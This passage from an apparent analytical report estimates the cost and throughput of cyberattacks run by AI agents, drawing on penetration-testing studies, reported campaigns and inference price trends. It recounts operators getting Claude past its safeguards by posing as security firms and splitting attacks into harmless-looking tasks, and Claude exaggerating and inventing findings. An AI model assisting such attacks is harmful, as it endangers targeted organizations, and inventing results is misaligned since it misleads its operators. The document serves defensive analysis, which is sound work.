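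*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides a human comparison. Ten security professionals each searched a university network of about 8,000 machines for at least ten hours. They submitted 69 valid findings, covering 49 distinct flaws. Together they found about seven times as many distinct flaws as the average participant found alone, so they wasted little effort on repeats.

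The researchers also tested ARTEMIS, a system in which a supervising model gives tasks to other agents and a separate module filters out duplicates and false alarms. Over the ten hours that counted, both versions submitted 11 findings:

| Version | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 throughout | $18.21 | 6 | About $30 |
| Several models | $59 | 9 | About $66 |

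The cheaper version loses its advantage if a person has to spend about an hour checking each submission at $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester. The more expensive version also found more serious flaws, which a simple count doesn't show. It used a mix of supervising models, which might reduce shared blind spots, but its other agents also ran on a different model from the cheaper version's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix.

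To measure what a team of agents adds, researchers need to compare it with a single agent given the same task and budget. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports a cost of $24.40 per successful exploit for a team using GPT-4, compared with $8.80 for the single GPT-4 agent described earlier. But only the single agent had descriptions of the flaws, so the difference doesn't show that teams are worse. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) uses a more informative design, starting with one agent and then adding others for reconnaissance, planning and evaluation.

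### Successes per day across many targets

With N agents working around the clock and runs of T hours, an attacker can try 24 × N / T targets a day. If b is the base rate and p is the chance that a run on a vulnerable target succeeds, then

successes per day = (24 × N / T) × b × p

Suppose an attacker has 100 agents, each run takes half an hour and costs $1, and p is 50%. The agents try 4,800 targets a day for $4,800. Suppose also that they wrongly report a break-in on 1% of the targets with no flaw, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check each report. The results depend heavily on the base rate:

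| Base rate | Successes per day | Cost per success | False alarms per day | Checking time per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 480 | $10 | 38 | 16 minutes |
| 2% | 48 | $100 | 47 | 30 minutes |
| 0.2% | 4.8 | $1,000 | 48 | 2.7 hours |
| 0.02% | 0.48 | $10,000 | 48 | 25 hours |

One operator who works eight hours can check 32 reports. At a 20% base rate, about six agents produce that many, so the other 94 add nothing unless the operator gets help or automates the checking. At a 0.2% base rate, more than 90% of the reports are false, and the operator confirms only about three break-ins a day.

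Human time per target can hide this problem. At a 2% base rate, checking takes only 18 seconds per target tried but half an hour per success, so testers should report both.

#### Estimating the base rate

Attackers often start with a list of systems that run a certain program, but few of those systems may be exploitable. Unit 42 found an example in the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent had accidentally published its working directory. The agent looked for flaws in two programs used to build automated workflows. It found 84 systems running one of them, Langflow. Only one of these systems was vulnerable, and its settings blocked the exploit.

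The agent then targeted n8n, which an internet search tool listed on 25,209 systems in China. It probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't exploit them because their forms required a login. It scanned more than 50 others and found no publicly accessible forms.

Testers should therefore count exploitable systems rather than vulnerable versions. The sample was also too small to show that the attack was hopeless. Even if all 90 or so systems had responded and none had been exploitable, that would have ruled out only a base rate above about 3%. Up to about 800 systems in China could still have been exploitable.

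### Designing a test of throughput

The campaign against online shops described earlier got into about one site in 12. That gives b × p, about 8%, but not b or p separately. Separating them requires a test in which the researchers know which targets have flaws.

One possible design uses 500 systems with varied software and settings. Fifty have an exploitable flaw, and some of the other 450 run software that looks vulnerable but isn't exploitable. The agents aren't told which systems are exploitable. One operator gets a fixed budget and 24 hours for the whole set. A total budget is more realistic than a cap per run, because an attacker can shift money from hopeless targets to promising ones.

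For every target, the testers record the cost and time of each attempt, whether the agent reported a break-in, and whether that report was true or a duplicate. They also record each time the operator steps in, for how long and why. They then repeat the test on the same budget with 1, 10 and 100 agents running at once. If successes per day stop rising, the testers should be able to tell from the records whether the money, the computers or the operator became the limit.

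The base rate in the test doesn't have to match the real one, because the testers can put their measured success and false-alarm rates into the formula with any base rate. A very low base rate would waste money, because a precise estimate of p requires many vulnerable systems. The 95% interval for p is 36% to 64% with 25 successes on 50 vulnerable systems, but 19% to 81% with five successes on ten. A smaller test with few vulnerable systems could still check whether agents behave differently when almost every attempt fails. Repeated runs on each vulnerable system would provide the data for ρ.

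No published test seems to combine all of this, but several cover parts of it:

- **Hidden decoys:** *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) includes decoy machines that the agent has to recognize for itself. The researchers limit each attempt and record its token cost, but they leave out the cost of running the agent's tools. They used o3-mini, an old model, partly because it was cheap.
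- **Many varied targets:** Carlini and colleagues made one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, or about one for every 700 runs. Nobody knows how many of the entry points had such a flaw, so this too is only b × p. The scan of 2,849 smart contracts described earlier has the same limitation.
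- **A live network:** The university study by Lin and colleagues had a fixed period and counted false alarms. But nobody knew how many flaws the network contained, and each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so the results can't show how strongly its failures are correlated. ARTEMIS had an average of 2.82 agents working at once, so the 8,000 machines were the size of the search area, not the number under attack at any moment.

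*Shell or Nothing* (2025) compares the cost and time of two agents only on machines that both broke into, using each agent's cheapest and quickest successful attempts on each machine. On 18 such machines, an agent called TermiAgent cost 7% as much as its rival and took 19% as long. Both agents faced the same machines, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. But because it leaves out failures, it can't be used to calculate either agent's cost per success or successes per day.

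### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how people and agents share the work of attacking many organizations. It describes the Chinese state-sponsored operation mentioned earlier, whose roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

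The operators chose the targets. They persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security companies, and their software divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Agents then worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives times for two examples:

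| Task | Agent time | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

An intrusion with both tasks would take 3 to 10 hours of agent time and 7 to 30 minutes of human time. At those ratios, one operator could run 20 or more intrusions at once. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many operators there were or whether the times are averages. People account for about 4% to 5% of the time in these examples, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort.

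At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the attackers got into one target in six.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. So the operators had to check its results carefully, and the few minutes in Anthropic's examples may not include all of that checking.

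Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, so it had good evidence for the request rate and the errors. But it didn't name the victims or publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the number of intrusions or the share of the work done by AI.

### Later campaigns with many victims

Few accounts of the 2026 campaigns give both the number of targets tried and the time taken, so successes per day are often impossible to calculate:

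| Campaign | Tried | Broken into | Period | Successes per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FortiGate firewalls | Unknown | Over 600 devices | 39 days | About 15 devices |
| One hacktivist | 42 organizations | At least 14 | About a month | About 0.5 |
| AI companies | About 30 | Unknown | About 4 days | Unknown |
| Online shops and other sites | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | Unknown | Unknown |
| PaperCut print software | Unknown | 395 organizations | Unknown | Unknown |

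#### Firewalls in 55 countries

The firewall figures come from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A Russian-speaking individual or small group used commercial AI services to help compromise devices in more than 55 countries. The attackers logged in through exposed management pages with weak passwords, and AWS saw no use of software flaws in the devices.

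The campaign reached many targets but mostly didn't get far into their networks. Some organizations owned several of the firewalls, so there were fewer victims than devices. AWS confirmed that the attackers got much further into several organizations' networks, but didn't say how many. The attackers mostly failed at anything beyond simple, automated attacks, and moved on when a network was well defended.

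The evidence is fairly strong because the attackers left their plans, tools and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. AWS's view that this scale would once have required a much larger and more skilled team is a judgment. Scripts could try common passwords on thousands of devices long before agents existed. AI contributed more clearly by writing the attackers' tools and planning their next steps inside a network.

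CyberInsider reports that server logs show one deployment processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. Dividing the 600 devices by that number wouldn't give a success rate, because each attempt began with a firewall's configuration file, and the attackers had thousands of stolen files.

#### Bursts and shared routes

*AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the PaperCut figures. The 26 seconds leave out the time spent preparing the attack and finding targets, so the rate in the headline can't be treated as a daily rate. If the attackers had kept it up, they would have broken into all 395 organizations in 16 minutes, or more than 36,000 in a day. At the 15 seconds per model call measured in ExploitGym, an agent could make only one call in 26 seconds, so the agents were probably working in parallel or running a script they had already prepared.

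The number of stolen credentials is an even less direct measure of how many targets were attacked. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal's multi-agent system, but a single poorly protected database can contain thousands of passwords.

The same problem appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and then took login tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, agents did nearly all the work. That is more than one customer per hour, but the customers were all reachable through one provider. Breaking into each one separately would probably have taken much longer.

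The attacks on AI companies are better evidence that agents can repeat a method. A Russian-speaking criminal found one route that worked, then had agents try it on about 30 companies, with small changes for each. The results of such attacks are likely to be correlated, because a defense that stops the route at one company may stop it at many others. Anthropic reports that the attacker never got the pre-release Claude model they were after.

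The hacktivist is the clearest case of one person handling many victims. They used AI at every stage and got into a third of the organizations that Anthropic tracked. The rate of one organization every two days is far below the burst rates in the headlines, but it includes the time spent stealing data and building a website to search it. Both campaigns come from a selection of Anthropic's most notable cases, so they don't show how well a typical attacker does.

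### What limits an attacker with many agents?

An attacker can't always run as many agents as they can pay for, because providers limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. Quantro Security's median exploit used 308,000 tokens in 11 minutes, or 28,000 a minute. An account limited to 2 million tokens a minute could therefore support about 70 such agents at once.

Providers also ban accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the study doesn't show how many attackers it missed or how quickly the banned ones came back. Anthropic banned the accounts used in the espionage campaign as it identified them over ten days.

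Attackers can avoid some of these limits with stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. The victim then pays for the tokens, and the attack looks like the victim's own activity. According to Anthropic, one stolen key supported attacks for about three weeks, and the hacktivist's month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen keys. The token price is a poor measure of what an attack costs these attackers, but the number of tokens still measures how much capacity they need.

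Attackers can also switch providers. The hacker in Unit 42's n8n case relied mainly on DeepSeek, and OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign. Attackers can avoid bans by running an open-weight model on private hardware, but then they need enough computers. Based on the agent's behavior, Unit 42 thinks it probed so few of the 25,209 n8n systems to save computing power.

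After a break-in, people are often the main limit on the scale of an attack. In the cases Anthropic investigated, humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. One group in China used teams of AI agents against about 50 organizations around the world, but did hands-on work only on victims in China.

If it takes one person three days to turn a break-in into money, a group of ten can handle about three a day. At a 2% base rate, the 100 agents in the earlier example would supply 48 break-ins a day, so the group would have to hire more people, automate more of the work or sell the rest to other criminals. States can share the work too. Anthropic found signs that the 2025 espionage group had passed its access to other teams.

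## From a test figure to the cost of a real attack

In most laboratory tests, the target has a flaw, nobody is defending it, and the run ends when the agent gets in. A criminal also has to find vulnerable targets, stay inside long enough to do something useful, and get paid. One way to estimate the cost of a real attack is to give each of these differences its own term:

cost per paying victim = F/S + (a × t/b + v) / (k × j) + M/j

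| Term | Meaning | How well it is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t | Laboratory cost per success | Measured |
| a | Change in the computing bill from tools, cheaper models, refusals, bans and infrastructure | Partly measured |
| b | Base rate: the share of targets with an exploitable flaw | Measured for a few kinds of target |
| v | Labor spent on checking, per real success | Some data |
| k | Chance that a break-in survives the defenders long enough to be useful | A few small tests |
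| j | Chance that a usable break-in brings in money | Mostly a guess |
| M | Cost of trying to make money from one usable break-in | Mostly a guess |
| F/S | One-off cost of building the agent, divided by the number of paying victims | Some data |

The attacker needs 1/j usable break-ins for every victim who pays, and 1/k successful attacks for every usable break-in. Every term except a can only raise the cost. Better tools, a cheaper model or stolen computing can bring a below 1, so a real attacker may spend less on tokens than the tester did.

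### Checking what the agent found

Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a search in which labor cost more than tokens. Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security used agents to scan plugins for WordPress, the website software. In 72 hours they found more than 300 critical zero-days, at an average of about $20 in tokens each. A person then spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each flaw. At $100 an hour, that labor adds $50 to $100, bringing the total to about $70 to $120 per verified flaw. Checking 300 flaws takes 150 to 300 hours, or roughly four to eight working weeks for one person.

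The estimate of $20 per flaw may be too high. The team's dashboard logged about 222 million tokens across 95 tasks. If those tokens were used to find 300 flaws at $20 each, they cost $27 per million, more than Anthropic charged even for output from Claude Opus 4.6. If $20 was instead the cost per task, the tokens cost about $9 per million and each flaw about $6. The $20 per flaw could still be right if the dashboard covered only part of the campaign. Labor is the larger cost in each case.

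Human researchers have been selling WordPress flaws for about the same price. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) reports that the company's bug bounty program paid $981,251 for 9,727 flaws over three years, an average of $101 each. TrendAI's Steven Yu warned that the $20 figure wouldn't apply to better-maintained software. Many WordPress plugins are the work of a single volunteer with no security budget.

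An attacker can avoid much of the checking. The researchers had to be sure of each flaw because they planned to report it, whereas an attacker can install the plugin, try the exploit and see whether it works. The TrendAI system automated a version of this test, which removed more than 80% of the false alarms before anyone looked at them. Wordfence describes its PRISM system as purely autonomous, and it produced 88 published flaws in 30 days. For simple web software, v could therefore be close to zero.

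An automatic test can show that a fault is real without showing that it is useful to an attacker. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have seen this twice. In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the project's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

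In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, this time with code to reproduce them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that 41 were real problems but only five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low rate. If each report took as long to check as a WordPress flaw, the checking cost $450 to $900 per confirmed vulnerability.

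Anthropic reported 112 real bugs to Firefox's developers, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 of them as accepted vulnerabilities. They estimate that if each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Nobody measured the hours, so the estimate only shows how large the cost could be.

These cases support measuring cost per validated finding, as *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends for agents that test networks. An attacker also needs the flaw to be worth exploiting, and a low-severity flaw in curl probably isn't, even if confirmed.

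### Tools, models and accounts

The software around the model can raise or lower the cost per success. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes PentestGPT v2, an agent with better-organized tools and a method for choosing which lead to follow. The agents it was compared with cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much per success. On a deliberately vulnerable practice network, PentestGPT v2 took over four of the five machines for about $28.50.

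In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), by contrast, adding elaborate security instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appears to have raised the cost per solved task. The published averages imply that Codex with GPT-5 cost about 40 cents per solved task without the instructions and 50 to 54 cents with them. Two other general-purpose coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, solved fewer tasks, but at about 22 cents each.

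An attacker may therefore not need to build much. The WordPress researchers built their system in three days. At $100 an hour, three eight-hour days cost $2,400 for each team member, or $8 per flaw. If only ten flaws had led to a payment, each member's time would have cost $240 per paying victim.

Switching models can save more. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on one range, The Last Ones, so an attacker could almost halve the cost with little loss in performance. DeepSeek V4-Pro saves money only if its runs succeed often enough. An attacker with a stolen API key pays nothing for tokens.

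Refusals and bans raise the cost of an attack, but nobody seems to have published by how much. Refusals depend partly on the agent software. When Lin and colleagues tested several agents on a university network, Claude Code refused the task, while their own agent, ARTEMIS, ran the same model without any refusals.

There is hardly any data on infrastructure costs either. Besides servers, an attacker may need things that agents can't easily get. Yu told Help Net Security that exploits stop when they require a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. An attacker can buy or steal these, but that takes money and time that the token bill doesn't include.

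### Comparing the agent with a hired expert

An attacker could also hire a person, so the price of human work puts the agent's cost in context. The best-known comparison is the university study by Lin and colleagues, published in December 2025. It tested ARTEMIS, the ten professionals and several other AI agents, all starting with a student's level of access. The researchers scored every valid finding for technical difficulty and potential harm. The best professional scored 111.4, and the better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals.

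The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour that the researchers give for an average American penetration tester. The paper's summary illustrates the cost advantage with the version that cost $18.21 an hour, but that version beat five of the ten.

The comparison depends heavily on the wage used. At $60 an hour, ten hours from each professional would have cost $6,000 in total, or $87 for each of the 69 valid findings they made between them. The researchers paid each person a flat $2,000, which comes to $290 per finding. The better version of ARTEMIS cost about $66 per finding, which is slightly less than the first figure and less than a quarter of the second.

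The scores also don't show that the people and ARTEMIS had different strengths. Eight of the ten people found a way to take over Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose web page wouldn't load in the participants' browsers. The researchers also gave ARTEMIS hints about four of the flaws it had missed, and it found all four, so it probably had more trouble knowing where to look than carrying out the attack. The study had only ten human participants and one run of each version, and the models are now more than a year old.

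A later paper, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), reports a much larger gap. It puts the cost of solving capture-the-flag puzzles at $109 for an agent called CAI and $17,218 for human labor, a ratio of 156. The human figure assumes $48.54 an hour, which implies about 355 hours of work. At the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed for an expert, those hours would cost about $85,000, and the ratio would rise to about 780 without any change in the agent.

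A fair baseline needs people with the right skills to attempt the same targets, with the same starting access and time. It should include the cost of both sides' failed attempts and the hours spent checking the agent's work. It should also let the people use AI, because an expert whom an attacker hires today will use it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) comes close to this design. It compares four agents with human teams on the same puzzles, limits what each agent can spend per puzzle, and uses Claude models that the teams could also consult. It found that poor prompting and gaps in knowledge often held the human teams back, so researchers should report participants' experience with AI as well as with hacking.

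### When somebody is defending

The university network was live, but Lin and colleagues didn't test whether the agents could avoid being stopped. The IT staff knew about the study and approved flagged actions they would normally have blocked.

AISI's ranges don't test this either, because no security team responds to the attacks. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy does test stronger security controls. GPT-5.6 Sol, which nearly completes The Last Ones, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, according to AISI, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The effect of stronger controls therefore depends heavily on the model, and an estimate based on Sol would have been out of date within months.

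Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Without opposition, the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, captured all 6 flags on a small test network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. When a single defending agent controlled every machine, the attacker captured none on either network. That defender cost as little as $1.31 to run. On the larger network, however, it stopped the attacker by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable, and a real company could hardly cut off its customers that way.

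Two more realistic networks gave mixed results:

| Network | Defender | Time | Machines taken over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology company | None | 4 hours 11 minutes | 11 |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours 9 minutes | 6 |
| Technology company | A smaller model | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 |
| Hospital group and government agency | None | About 48 hours over several sessions | 16 |
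| Hospital group and government agency | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 hours 53 minutes | 0 |
| Hospital group and government agency | A smaller model | 4 hours 39 minutes | 0 |

On the company network, the stronger defender changed the passwords but left the default ones on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, read the new passwords in its logs, and still took over the network. If token use rises in proportion to time, this defender tripled the cost of the attack.

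On the second network, the stronger defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model got the same result while guarding mostly the wrong places, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. These results therefore don't show how much active defense helped. In one undefended session of about four hours, the attacker took over three machines, which is weak evidence that active defense made some difference.

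The defenders also had advantages that most companies' staff lack. They started 30 minutes early, knew the whole network, and had no other work. Each combination of network and defender had only one defended run, so these tests can't give a reliable value for k.

Commercial security products can also respond without a person. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested an automated attack tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai, against Microsoft's Defender XDR. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs made Defender treat the machines as high-risk. It locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacks so quickly that several tests in a row recorded almost nothing. The researchers then had to clear the alerts between runs. A real intruder can't clear them, so a second attempt on the same network may be harder than the first. Laboratory tests that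 reset their targets won't capture this effect.

Detection is far from certain, though. Prinos and Brush cite a study in which most of 11 commercial products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. Another study found that security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of which came from real attacks.

Detection also makes speed more valuable. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of catching an intruder in each hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and an attack of that length would have a 45% chance of finishing before it was caught. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which lowers the chance to 11%. If runs cost the same per hour as they did in AISI's test, and spending stops when the intruder is caught, each success costs an average of about $260 with the faster model and $1,550 with the slower one. Without defenders,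 the costs were $168 and $429. The 5% is invented, but any steady risk of detection widens the gap between the two models.

Even an undetected intruder can lose access if somebody changes a password or installs an update. No published test seems to measure how long access lasts, so this part of k is a guess.

### From access to money

The table below changes one term at a time to show which terms matter most. The value of t is $28.50, the cost of the PentestGPT v2 run, counting the takeover of four machines as one success. Every other value is invented. The middle values give a cost of about $17,200 per paying victim.

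| Term | Middle value | Total with a better value for the attacker | Total with a worse value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing bill (a) | 1 | $14,350 at 0.5 | $22,900 at 2 |
| Base rate (b) | 10% | $12,600 at 50% | $40,000 at 2% |
| Checking (v) | $50 | $16,400 at $10 | $26,200 at $500 |
| Surviving the defenders (k) | 50% | $14,200 at 90% | $44,000 at 10% |
| Getting paid (j) | 10% | $6,100 at 30% | $56,200 at 3% |
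| Trying to get paid (M) | $1,000 | $9,200 at $200 | $57,200 at $5,000 |
| Building the agent (F/S) | $500 | $16,700 at $10 | $21,700 at $5,000 |

With these values, the two terms about getting paid matter most and have the least evidence behind them. Free tokens would lower the total by only a third, to $11,500. The result would differ for an attacker who steals from smart contracts, where a successful exploit moves the money directly and M is small.

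The risk model of a ransomware group described earlier offers a rough check. Its ten members make 200 attacks a year and get paid in 6.4% of them, or about 13 times, so each ransom takes about 0.8 years of one person's work. If each member earns $50,000 a year, the labor costs roughly $39,000 per ransom, which is more than the $17,200 in the example but far less than the $165,000 the group collects each time. Agents could take over the part of that work that is the intrusion itself. How far the total cost can fall will depend largely on how much of the remaining work they could do, such as negotiating and laundering the money.

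### Does cheap discovery make attacks cheap?

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They split the cost of a defender's search into five parts: generating possible flaws, validating them, proving that they matter, preparing repairs, and getting those repairs reviewed and released. Models have made the first part very cheap, but the other four still cost money.

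Unlike a defender, an attacker can skip the repairs but needs an exploit that works reliably on a defended system. Against a phone or browser, this usually means a chain of several exploits, because the attacker has to get through each layer of defense separately. A flaw that crashes a program may not lead to an exploit at all, or may lead to one that the next layer stops. That is why brokers pay millions for a complete chain, however cheap flaws become. Pesoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws. The attempts produced two crude exploits, at about $2,000 each, which worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's defenses.

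They also argue that attackers don't need new flaws if an easier way in exists. According to Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 20% of cases, using stolen or abused passwords in 22%, and phishing in 16%. By the end of 2025, only about 1% of the flaws published that year had been used in confirmed attacks. If a stolen password costs less than an exploit for the same company, a sensible attacker buys the password, and cheaper exploits won't change that choice until they cost less than the password.

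Exploit writing has also become cheaper, though, which weakens part of the argument. Mythos Preview's V8 exploits, described earlier, cost about $1,400 per flaw with V8's own defenses switched on, less than the $2,000 for a crude Firefox exploit with defenses removed. The software and the tasks differed, and the V8 agents also had the patch to work from, so the two prices don't measure a trend. But they do show that the cost of writing exploits doesn't stay fixed as discovery gets cheaper.

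Agents can also chain flaws. In the WordPress study, an agent found a way to roll a plugin back to an older version, recognized that the older version had other flaws, and combined the two into a working attack. Yu said nobody had prompted it to. GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy, which had no planted route, is stronger evidence because the network was better protected.

The argument still fits the hardest targets. Mythos Preview scanned Linux several thousand times without producing a working remote attack, and nobody seems to have published what it costs to use agents to build a complete, reliable exploit chain against an up-to-date phone. The argument fits small web applications much less well, because finding a flaw in one often nearly amounts to exploiting it. Pesoli and colleagues themselves expect future systems to speed up exploit writing as well as discovery.

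Their claim that repair is becoming the bottleneck has held up better. Firefox's well-funded team, using its own automated system, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone. Smaller projects can't fix bugs at that rate. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 reports sent to curl, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and most of the repairs had needed human work even where the agent suggested a patch. Yu says organizations that process flaw reports, including the US standards agency NIST, have large backlogs.

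Slow repair also helps attackers, because flaws that defenders have found but not fixed keep the base rate high. In the example above, raising the base rate from 10% to 50% saves the attacker more than halving the token bill would. Finding flaws more cheaply can therefore make attacks cheaper, even if writing an exploit costs as much as before, as long as reports of the flaws become public before most users have installed a fix.

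## Projecting how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Every cost given so far applies to a particular date. Anyone planning defenses for next year needs to know how much cheaper the same attacks will be by then.

The fixed-capability cost is the lowest price at which any available model can do a given task at a given date. It is the frontier cost-of-pass that Erol and colleagues defined, leaving out the human expert. For any one model, the cost has three parts:

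cost per success = price per token × tokens per run / success rate

The price here is an average over all the kinds of token in the run. The parts can move in different directions, as in this invented comparison of two models on the same task:

| | Last year's model | This year's model | Effect on the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $2 | Doubles it |
| Tokens per run | 40 million | 10 million | Cuts it to a quarter |
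| Success rate | 4% | 20% | Cuts it to a fifth |
| Cost per success | $1,000 | $100 | Cuts it to a tenth |

Someone who looked only at the price list would think the task had become twice as expensive.

The success rate can matter most for tasks that models can barely do. In Irregular's network challenge, which cost $965 per success, a failed run cost about $42 and a successful one about $7. If a newer model succeeded in half its runs and each kind of run still cost the same, the attacker would pay for one failed run per success. Each success would then cost about $49, roughly a twentieth as much.

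### Why the newest model can cost more

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because the best model is often larger and reasons for longer. In their example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a new record score takes a hundred times as much computing, setting the record costs ten times as much as before.

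An attacker who only wants to repeat last year's attack doesn't have to pay for record-setting performance. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, report that running one prototype for a few hours on a reasoning model can cost thousands of dollars, and that the same prototype can cost 10 to 100 times less on a model that doesn't reason before answering. They don't compare the models' success rates, so these figures show how much the cost of a run depends on the model, but not how much a successful attack costs.

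A newer model can also be cheaper to use despite a higher price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share in December. The total cost fell only to about a third, so each output token must have cost nearly three times as much.

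The newest model is sometimes cheaper on the hardest task too. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

### How fast prices have fallen

In this section, a fall of 5x a year means something that costs $100 today will cost $20 in a year. Published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than 2x to 900x, mainly because they measure different things.

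The 900x figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Its *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) tracks the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40x a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the fall ranged from 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. With only the data from 2024 onward, the median was 200x.

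These are prices per token, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they use many more tokens. That makes the figures hard to apply to agents, which reason at length. Some of the trends may also rest on as few as four models. But Epoch AI checked six of the trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar falls. Where the two measures differed most, the full cost fell 200x a year and the price per token fell 400x.

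Gundlach and colleagues measured the full cost in every case, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main estimates are much lower:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

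The programming benchmark is the most similar to hacking but has the weakest data. Its interval extends below 1x, so the cost may have risen.

How fast the cost fell also depended on the score. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x for the lowest. A hacking task that only the best models can do now may therefore get cheaper much faster than one that small models can already do.

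#### Separating efficiency from profit margins

A provider can cut its price because the model has become cheaper to run or because it has accepted a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it.

On the science questions, the cost with open-weight models fell 4.6x a year. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2x for better algorithms, a category that also covers better training data. The remaining factor, from 4.6x to 5.3x, is about 1.15, which they attribute to competition. The same method gives these figures for both benchmarks:

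| Part of the yearly fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |
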